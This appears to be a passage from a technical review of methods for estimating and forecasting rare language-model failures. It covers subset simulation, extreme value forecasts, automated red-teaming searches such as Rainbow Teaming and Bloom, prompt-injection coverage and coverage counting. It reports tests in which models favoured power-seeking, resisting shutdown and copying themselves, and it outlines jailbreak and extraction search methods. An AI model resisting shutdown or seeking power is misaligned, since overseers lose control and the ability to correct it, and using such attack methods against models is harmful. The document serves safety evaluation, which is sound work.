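p = p₀^(m−1) × n_F/N

Here p₀ is the share of inputs that passes each intermediate threshold, m is the number of levels including the last, N is the number of inputs at the last level, and n_F is the number of those that are failures. If p₀ is 0.1, there are three intermediate thresholds, and 30% of the inputs at the last level are failures, then p = 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003.

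With 1,000 inputs at the first level and 900 new ones at each of the other three, this takes 3,700 runs. If the inputs at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 114,000 runs to match it. The real error is larger because many of the inputs are variations on the same few survivors.

Subset simulation needs a score that rises before the failure occurs, so that it can use intermediate thresholds. Response length rises gradually and provides many of them. Whether an agent deleted a database is a yes-or-no outcome, so a tester would need some measure of how close the agent came to deleting it.

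*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a fixed prompt. The tester pauses the model partway through many responses and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. The tester then copies the ones that seem more likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted partial responses looks dangerous. Its weight is 0.01, so if the tester splits it into 50 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0002. If five of the copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001.

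The tested model generates all the text, so the tester doesn't need to train a proposal model. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, although bad groups make it less precise. If the tester later changes the definition of failure, the same responses can still give an unbiased estimate, whereas a proposal model built for the old definition may rarely produce the new kind of failure.

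### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used subset simulation on ten open models and two commercial ones. Its method, RareTrap, needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on a model they access over the internet. RareTrap measures extremely long responses and extremely repetitive ones, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the way that dangerous advice is.

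To have a distribution of prompts to sample from, the team turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens with the help of a small language model's vocabulary. Slightly different numbers give a slightly different prompt, which lets the program search near the prompts that have already produced long responses. One run estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, would use at least 20,000 tokens:

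| Level | Threshold in tokens | Share that reached it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

The result is about one in 3,000 after 3,700 runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all the GPT-5.4 responses that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning had used every token, so the user would have received no text.

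Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities hold only for their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The probabilities also depend heavily on how the prompts are built. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, which suggests that they were unlike ordinary requests.

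Models can still be compared if they are all given the same prompts, though their order might change with a different set. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate of overlong responses among the ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In four settings where the team also ran plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the margin of error. The team makes no claim about accuracy for probabilities lower than those it checked.

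### The choice of distribution, and the judge

All of these methods estimate a probability under a distribution the tester chose. Kim and colleagues treated every version of a word problem as equally likely, Wu and Hilton used random tokens, and Angell and colleagues estimated a probability for each request separately. A developer who wants the failure rate in actual use must also know how often people send each kind of prompt. Forecasting the worst failures among billions of prompts requires a further step, such as extrapolating from the highest risk scores.

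Companies with records of real use could apply importance sampling to them. For example, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky ChatGPT conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a filter could pick out 1% of conversations that contained 90% of the failures. A tester who sampled only from that 1% would find failures 90 times as often as in a plain random sample. The other 10% of failures would be spread over the remaining 99% of conversations, where they would be harder to find than in a plain random sample, so the failures the filter missed would soon become the main source of uncertainty.

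Sampling more responses does not correct errors made by the judge that labels failures. If an automated judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, a model with a true failure rate of one in a million will appear to fail about 100 times as often as it does. Importance sampling would produce the same wrong estimate with fewer samples. People can check the flagged responses by hand, but to find failures the judge missed, they would have to read the responses it passed, nearly all of which are safe.

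The best method also depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested Wu and Hilton's small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs because none of the inputs it sampled caused them. They developed a stepwise method, similar to subset simulation, that works on the model's internal numbers. It was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's curve-fitting approach when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the older approach could do better because it tends to estimate too high. That bias may reasonably be preferred when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept, but not when deciding which of many minor faults to fix first.

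## Can the worst failures in deployment be forecast from a small test?

A developer who knows the failure probability of every test prompt still has to predict what will happen when millions of other prompts arrive. The worst of those will probably be riskier than any test prompt because there are so many more of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict how much riskier. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate floods higher than any on record.

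### From failure probabilities to a forecast

A single response either is a failure or isn't. A prompt's failure probability p is more informative, because it separates a prompt that nearly causes failures from one that comes nowhere close, even if neither has caused one yet. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a risk score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
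3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest counts as a score that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches, the next as one that about two in 1,000 reach, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to rarer prompts.

The result is a formula for the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

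score = α + β × log₁₀ n

where α and β come from the fitted line. Suppose that one prompt in 100 exceeds a score of −3 and one in 1,000 exceeds −2.5. (The numbers are invented, and a real forecast would use ten scores, not two.) The score rises by 0.5 each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so the line is −4 + 0.5 × log₁₀ n.

| One prompt in | Exceeds a score of | Failure probability at that score |
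|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 10,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

If the line holds, an ordinary test of 1,000 prompts with one response each has only about a one in 1,600 chance of producing any failure. In a deployment of a million prompts, the riskiest prompt would produce a failure about 7% of the time. The chance of at least one failure across the deployment would be higher, about 46%, because many slightly less risky prompts add to the total.

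The first two rows also show why the method takes the logarithm twice. The failure probability rises about 2,700-fold from the first row to the second. If it kept rising at that rate, it would be 1.4% for one prompt in 10,000 and an impossible 3,700% for one in 100,000. The risk score avoids this because it rises without limit as p approaches 100%.

Small errors in the measured scores greatly change a forecast that extrapolates this far. If one prompt in 1,000 exceeded −2.6 instead of −2.5, the forecast for one in ten million would be 7% instead of 19%. If one in 1,000 exceeded −2.4, it would be 37%.

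The straight line is an assumption. According to extreme value theory, the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and a straight line fits the one called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the straight line partly by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a language model's prediction error to the amount of training. They do not prove that risk scores must follow a straight line, so the method should be judged by how well it predicts.

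### How accurate were the forecasts?

To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological topics, such as how to make chlorine gas. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts on each topic. The team then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others that they had set aside. They did this for two Claude models and the base models those came from.

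In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. A developer can calculate the probability of a given sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, so the method can use values as small as two in a billion. The team compared its forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

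| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per prompt | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A few very large misses account for much of the typical 50-fold error. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. In most of those misses, the forecast and true probabilities were probably both tiny, because the average error was less than two percentage points.

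Larger tests gave better forecasts. When the team used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, includes the 86% figure but not the 72%. Forecasts of the riskiest prompt were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

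A model could reveal the same information in many other sentences, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test. They sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold. When no test prompt had a failure probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This is the most useful result for a developer, although the paper does not report how often the method raised false alarms.

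The team also forecast misaligned choices. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error for the worst system prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. On questions where no test prompt had made the model favor the misaligned answer, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method had a smaller advantage in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

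None of these tests extended the line by more than about three orders of magnitude. A later test by Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

### Three sources of error

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it would make the forecast much too warm. Schwarzer and Niekum examined when the pattern in risk scores might break in a similar way.

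The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and that the test contains the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into noise, curvature and the effect of a missing kind of input.

Noise comes from which prompts happen to be in the test. The method assumes that about 1 in 1,000 prompts reach the highest score in a test of 1,000, but the true rate might be 1 in 300 or 1 in 5,000. This error follows the same distribution for every model once it is adjusted for how spread out the model's highest scores are. It usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast for 100 times as many prompts as in the test would be correct for about 460 times as many. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer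 and Niekum derive a correction that removes the bias, but the random variation remains.

The straight-line forecast is too high if the scores climb more slowly as prompts become rarer, and too low if they climb faster.

If the test lacks a kind of input that causes failures, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a large margin. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 in the invented example uses an unusual trick that works 69% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the fitted line stays the same. Over ten million prompts, the line predicts about six failures, but the hundred or so prompts with the trick would add about 69 more.

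Schwarzer and Niekum point out that common inputs may reveal very little about how risky a model is on rare ones. In that case, no formula based only on the common inputs can forecast the risk, however sophisticated it is. Even a test that closely resembles real use can have this problem. They prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

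### Real prompts

To see whether this happens with real users, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 English prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true probability for the riskiest prompt was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest error from a model with one billion parameters and the largest from one with 27 billion. The error did not consistently rise or fall with model size in either of the two families tested.

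These factors are worst cases, and 44 prompts is a very small test. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm, since a reply can quote an insult to condemn it. Still, the result shows that the forecast can be much too low on prompts that nobody designed to defeat it.

In other measurements on WildChat, with tests of 5,000 prompts and deployments of 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including reply length and toxicity. Schwarzer and Niekum think that some of these scores have a ceiling, which the line does not account for. For one score, again based on offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000, although the deployment was always ten times the size of the test. A developer therefore cannot assume that the forecast errs on the safe side, or correct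 it by a fixed factor.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Afterwards, a small test of new prompts should give a better forecast.

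Training a model to make its failures more predictable can make the model worse. If the forecast is too low, training could correct it by making the model more likely to fail on the test prompts. This happened in an early version of the experiment, where the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

The safeguard is a filter that passes on an adjustment to a prompt's score only if it would lower that prompt's risk. This doesn't guarantee that risk falls overall, because all prompts share the same model, and lowering the risk of one can raise the risk of another. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore also measured the actual risk after training. When they added the filter to the early version, the model became much safer but the forecast got worse. Both safety and the forecast improved only after further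 changes, including drawing a new random split at every step.

Most of the results come from two toy settings. In the password game, a small language model has a secret word in its instructions and must never reveal it. Most prompts are moderately effective attempts to extract the word, but 0.32% contain a string of text that a computer search found to be especially effective. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains some. The other setting is a small grid in which a simulated agent must reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps, and the rest have none.

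| Method | Reduction in squared error, password game | Reduction in squared error, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk or improve performance | less than 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | less than 6-fold | 6-fold |

In the password game, a typical forecast went from being off by a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. In the grid, the new training did no better than ordinary training until the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, which brought the reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold. Both settings include a rare, dangerous kind of input by design, so they show that the method can fix this problem but not how often it occurs.

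Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model in a harder version of the game. The password appeared in 388 replies before training, in 170 of those only after the first token, and in none after training.

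The first models that Schwarzer and Niekum trained on real prompts, toxic ones from WildChat, had better forecasts and much lower risk scores. But the ones they checked could no longer give usable answers to ordinary questions, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the squared error 3.2-fold and improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 new sets of prompts. Those models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

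The largest model trained had eight billion parameters. Training requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so the method saves work only if the developer will later need many forecasts from small tests. It can correct for a rare kind of input only if the training prompts include some examples of it.

### What can a forecast replace?

A forecast can replace much of the need for larger tests on the same kind of prompt. If a developer has risk scores for 1,000 prompts and wants to know about 100,000 similar ones, the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that the forecast will usually be right to within a factor of ten, which is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one. Importance sampling works by making failures happen often, but this method needs no actual failures, which is an advantage when a failure during testing could do damage.

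There is much less evidence that forecasts hold for deployments of billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues argue that these would need only slightly more extrapolation, because the scale is logarithmic. But going from 1,000 prompts to ten billion means extending the line by seven orders of magnitude, more than twice as far as anyone has checked, and any bend in the tail could cause a larger error over that distance. Starting from a million prompts would reduce the extrapolation to four orders of magnitude.

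A larger test requires more estimates of p, which can take a lot of computation. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little, but most failures can take many forms. If a developer samples 500 responses to a prompt and none is a failure, the estimate of p is zero, which gives no usable risk score. Parulekar and Liu suggest using rare-event methods to estimate p more precisely for the forecast. For an agent that works for hours, even 500 runs of a single task may be too many.

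A forecast predicts one kind of failure, which the developer has to define in advance, on inputs like those in the test, so the developer still has to choose what to test. Making a separate forecast for each high-stakes stratum partly avoids the problem of missing inputs. The hypothetical health assistant receives 100 messages a day about overdoses in progress, or 36,500 a year. With a test of 1,000 overdose messages, the developer would have to extrapolate only about 37-fold to cover a year of use, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. In their tests on dangerous information, every prompt in a set was likewise about the same topic. An unusual kind of overdose message could still be missing from the 1,000.

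Attackers also make forecasting harder because they do not send prompts at random. Someone who changes their approach after every refusal can reach a failure much sooner than a forecast based on independent prompts would suggest, and Jones and colleagues did not test this. A forecast can still help red teams decide where to focus. In one experiment, the choice was between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecast's accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

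Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, as real prompts arrive. New kinds of input would then enter the data without anyone having to anticipate them, and a developer might see the highest scores rise before the first failure. Developers could also forecast from replayed conversations before release, since only counting the failures in them is unreliable when failures are very rare. Neither approach gives any warning if the first prompt of a new kind causes a catastrophe.

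## How are rare and adversarial test cases made, and how is their coverage counted?

Records of real use contain few emergencies or skilled attacks, and forecasts cannot supply missing kinds of input because they extend patterns in the cases testers already have. Testers therefore have to make many of these cases themselves. They can ask experts to write them, make real cases more extreme, have another model generate them, or run an automated search for failures. Every method leaves gaps, so testers also need a way to count what they have covered.

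### Experts and altered cases

Experts usually start from a list of hazards and write cases for each one. This is the most direct way to test a danger that has never appeared in a log, but it is slow, and a case labeled with a hazard may not contain it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Some of the "adult content" prompts asked only for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven borderline and two harmless.

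The way people write test cases affects how useful the cases are. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants who built up a test set while refining a model's behavior marked a failure at least once on 93 of their 179 cases (52%), compared with 23 of 86 (27%) in the baseline condition. Their cases also covered a wider range of meanings, partly because they wrote more of them.

A tester can also take a real case and make it more extreme, as researchers did with the vital signs of intensive-care patients. To test a health assistant, the tester could turn a real question about taking two tablets into a message from someone who has taken 20. The rest of the message stays realistic, and the tester knows what changed. But an expert has to check the new case, because the right answer may have changed too.

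Changing the form of a request can matter as much as changing its content. *AutoPI* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It cites an experiment in which presenting one attempt to leak data in a different form raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%.

### Cases written by another model

Language models can write cases much faster than people can. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a free tool from Anthropic that turns a description of a behavior into a complete test. It works in four stages:

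1. A model reads the description, along with any examples, and works out what the test should measure.
2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring out the behavior.
3. It runs each scenario with the tested model, playing the part of the user and making up the responses of any software tools.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, such as going along with a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. Each test had 100 scenarios, and the team ran it three times on each model. Designing and generating all four tests took a few days.

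To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering the user. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often. The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure may be slightly inflated, because the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes.

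A low elicitation rate can mean that the tested model is safe or that the model running the test is bad at provoking the behavior. One of the ten altered models was supposed to become increasingly cheerful. It scored only about one point higher than the normal model when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but about six points higher when other models ran the same scenarios. The content of the scenarios also depends on which model writes them. In a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

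Rankings can be more stable than rates. In Bloom's tests of whether models favor themselves when asked to judge neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three Claude models shifted considerably depending on how long the testing model reasoned. Bloom's rates come from scenarios that a model invented to bring out a behavior, so they do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

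### Search that rewards failures

An automated search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, which makes it better at finding failures. But a search rewarded for every success tends to repeat whatever worked. *AutoPI* gives several examples. Two of the seven strategies in a system called PIMiner supplied about 80% of the examples it learned from. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer, settled on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defender. Google DeepMind tries to prevent this by rewarding its red teamer for fundamentally different techniques rather than new wordings of old ones.

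Quality-diversity search takes a more structured approach by keeping the best attack of every kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, introduced it to the red teaming of language models. They set up a grid with ten categories of risk, such as self-harm or criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In each round:

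1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell as the target, favoring cells where the existing attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell's risk and style. The program discards the new version if its wording is too close to the original.
3. The tested model answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the target cell. Whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer keeps the place.

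The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, because under scoring, a prompt that reached the maximum could never be replaced. Borrowing prompts from other cells also helps, since a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when the researchers confined each prompt to its own cell or made the search start from scratch each time.

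After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid produced unsafe answers from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept the grid. Ruby Teaming, for example, added a memory of earlier prompts, according to *RainbowPlus* (2025).

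Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a larger grid of 14 risks by 11 styles, or 154 cells. They trained four attacking models and assigned each one some of the styles. An attacker received the highest reward when its prompt produced an unsafe answer and also matched the cell it had been asked to fill. The table shows the share of cells that contained at least one prompt at the end, for three tested models. GFlowNets, an earlier method of training an attacker, aims for varied prompts but does not use the grid.

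| Source of prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public prompts | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The comparison with GFlowNets is the fairest, because Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from the public prompts, while the trained attackers started from an improved set. Much of the gain came before the search began. An attacker trained only on examples labeled by risk and style, with no reward for success, filled 75% to 83% of the cells.

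Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% of the grid in Wang and colleagues' tests, whereas the original version always filled its whole grid. Part of the difference is probably due to how prompts were assigned to cells, along with the larger grid and different starting prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues assumed that each new prompt belonged in the cell it was written for. Wang and colleagues had other models decide, so a prompt that was supposed to use slang might count as a plain request.

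The labels affect the new method's results too. Wang and colleagues add up a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 for the prompt in each cell, so the highest possible total is 154. When a different model relabeled the styles, the totals fell by 2% to 10%, but the trained methods kept the same ranking. The researchers did not test a different list of risks or styles.

### Counting categories and combinations

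The simplest coverage measure is the number of cases in each category. It is easy to check, but it doesn't measure variety within a category, and it is almost meaningless when categories are broad. A test with six categories could cover all of them with six prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a search reached, but also reports the failures' severity, novelty and reproducibility, and how often experts found a reported failure to be a false alarm.

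A finer measure counts combinations of factors. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, so engineers often settle for every pair of values. A set of tests that achieves this is a covering array. Suppose a health assistant's tests vary the patient's age, the tone of the message and whether it includes all the important details. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

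| Test | Patient | Tone | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | Calm | Complete |
| 2 | Adult | Panicked | Missing |
| 3 | Child | Calm | Missing |
| 4 | Child | Panicked | Complete |

Covering pairs saves more tests as the number of factors grows. With ten factors of five levels each, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. The method assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors at once, according to *TestifAI* (2026), which tests neural networks on inputs altered to different degrees. The four tests above omit a panicked message about a child with details missing, which might be the most dangerous case. Covering combinations of three or four factors would reduce the risk of missing such a case but take more tests. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, used four-way combinations as a comparison because its full grid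 was too large to fill.

The result also depends on how the tester defines a factor, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains in a study of models that answer questions about images. A tester might alter an image in four ways and reword the question in four ways, with three strengths for each way. If "image change" and "question change" are two factors with 12 values each, covering every pair of values takes 144 tests. If the type and strength of each change are separate factors, making four in total, 16 tests are enough. Both test sets would have "100% pairwise coverage".

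### Measuring variety without categories

Testers can measure how varied the prompts are without using fixed categories. A program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between the embeddings indicates how much the prompts differ in meaning.

Wang and colleagues object that prompts can be far apart on this measure and still use the same attack on the same kind of risk. Two role-play prompts about different crimes may share few words and little meaning but exploit the same weakness. Prompts can also be close together and carry very different risks. "I took two tablets" and "I took 20 tablets" would probably have very similar embeddings, although only the second may be an emergency.

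*RACC* (2026) measures coverage from the tested model's internal activity, focusing on patterns related to safety. Adding redundant or invalid prompts to a test barely increased its coverage score, and replacing useful prompts with them lowered it markedly. This fixes a weakness of simple counts, which rise with every duplicate. A higher score still doesn't guarantee that a test finds more failures. *M³-Test* cites research showing that tests that activate more of a network's neurons are not always better at finding defects, so it judges a test set by the failures it exposes.

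*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes a contest between programs that test an in-car assistant. The organizers pooled the failures that all the programs had found, sorted them into groups of similar inputs, and calculated the share of groups that each program had reached. This rewards a program for finding different failures instead of many copies of one. However, the share depends on who else takes part. If a program reaches four of five known groups, its coverage is 80%. If a new competitor then finds five more groups, the first program's coverage drops to 40%, although its tests have not changed. The calculation also leaves out groups that no program has found.

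### A filled cell is not a passed one

Studies count coverage differently. In aviation, a bin counts as filled when it contains a test case. Wang and colleagues count a cell as filled when any prompt belongs in it, whatever answer the prompt receives. Their method filled 96% of the grid for Llama-3.1-8B, but the average harmfulness score in the filled cells was about 0.69 out of 1, so some of those prompts probably had little success. *AutoPI* counts a combination as covered only once an attack succeeds.

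Developers want high coverage in the first two cases because it means the test has tried many kinds of input. When coverage counts successful attacks, a high figure is a bad sign for the model's safety. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which measures how many policy categories a red team can find violations in, notes that a higher figure can mean either a better red team or a less safe model.

An empty cell in such a grid is just as ambiguous, because the model may resist that kind of attack or the search may have been too weak to find one that works. Running the same search on a model with a known weakness, as Gupta and colleagues did with their altered models, helps distinguish the two. If the search misses a fault the tester planted, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence of safety.

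Coverage reports would be clearer if they gave separate figures for cells tried, cells where an attack succeeded, and attempts per cell. Even if many attempts in a cell have all failed, a different attempt might still succeed.

### How much is still unseen?

When a search keeps turning up new types of failure, it has clearly not found them all. The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of a type that has not appeared before:

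chance of a new type ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of cases so far and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 real conversations at random and finds 40 failures of ten types:

| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Invented source | 15 |
| Outdated advice | 9 |
| Wrong unit | 5 |
| Missed warning sign | 4 |
| Ignored allergy | 2 |
| Five other types | 1 each |

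The estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so about one conversation in 200 should contain a type of failure that the tester has not seen. Since 4% of conversations contain a failure, about one failure in eight would be of a new type.

This works because a conversation picked at random from the sample can stand in for the next new one. Exactly five of the 1,000 conversations are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 999, so the chance that a new conversation will be of an unseen type is about five in 1,000.

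The estimate does not measure how many types are missing or how serious they are. The 0.5% could consist of one fairly common type or hundreds of very rare ones, and a type that occurs once in a million conversations would hardly change the estimate. The estimate is based on only five types seen once, so the true figure could plausibly be half or twice as large.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states that the formula requires independent draws from a single distribution. Red teams rarely work that way. Suppose a team finds five new failures and then tries three variations on each. If the variations also succeed, no type has appeared only once, and the estimate falls to zero even though the team has learned nothing about the types it hasn't found. If a team discards every repeat, all its types will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be 100% however long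 it searches.

When a search learns as it runs, its chance of finding a particular error rises. An estimate based on its past record can then be too low, because the record includes many attempts from when the search was less effective. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this problem "adaptive bias" in a 2021 paper for the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE, and propose other estimators that allow for it.

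The practical effect may be small in some settings. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) had earlier applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software to find faults. Böhme compares this to an ecologist estimating how many species remain undiscovered in a forest. In tests on six open-source programs, totaling 8.2 months of computing, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer used earlier inputs to choose new ones. But fuzzing uses far more inputs than red teaming. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote, while a red team may have only a few thousand cases.

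Even a correct estimate applies only to the source of the cases. If the tester draws prompts from a generator, it measures the chance that the generator's next prompt will reveal a new type of failure, which may be very different from the chance that a user's next prompt will. The estimate can still help the tester choose where to look next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* applies it separately to each of several sources. If 100 random cases from one generator include 12 types of failure seen only once, and 400 from another include eight, the estimates are 12% and 2%, so the first generator is the better choice for the next batch.

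### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked by some chosen standard, rather than the share of attempts that worked. A tester can therefore raise the rate by allowing more tries per request, without improving the attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B and an older one on 31%. The new method had 392 tries per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising response. The older method had one final response per request. Because the new method had many more responses to choose from, the two rates do not show which jailbreak is better.

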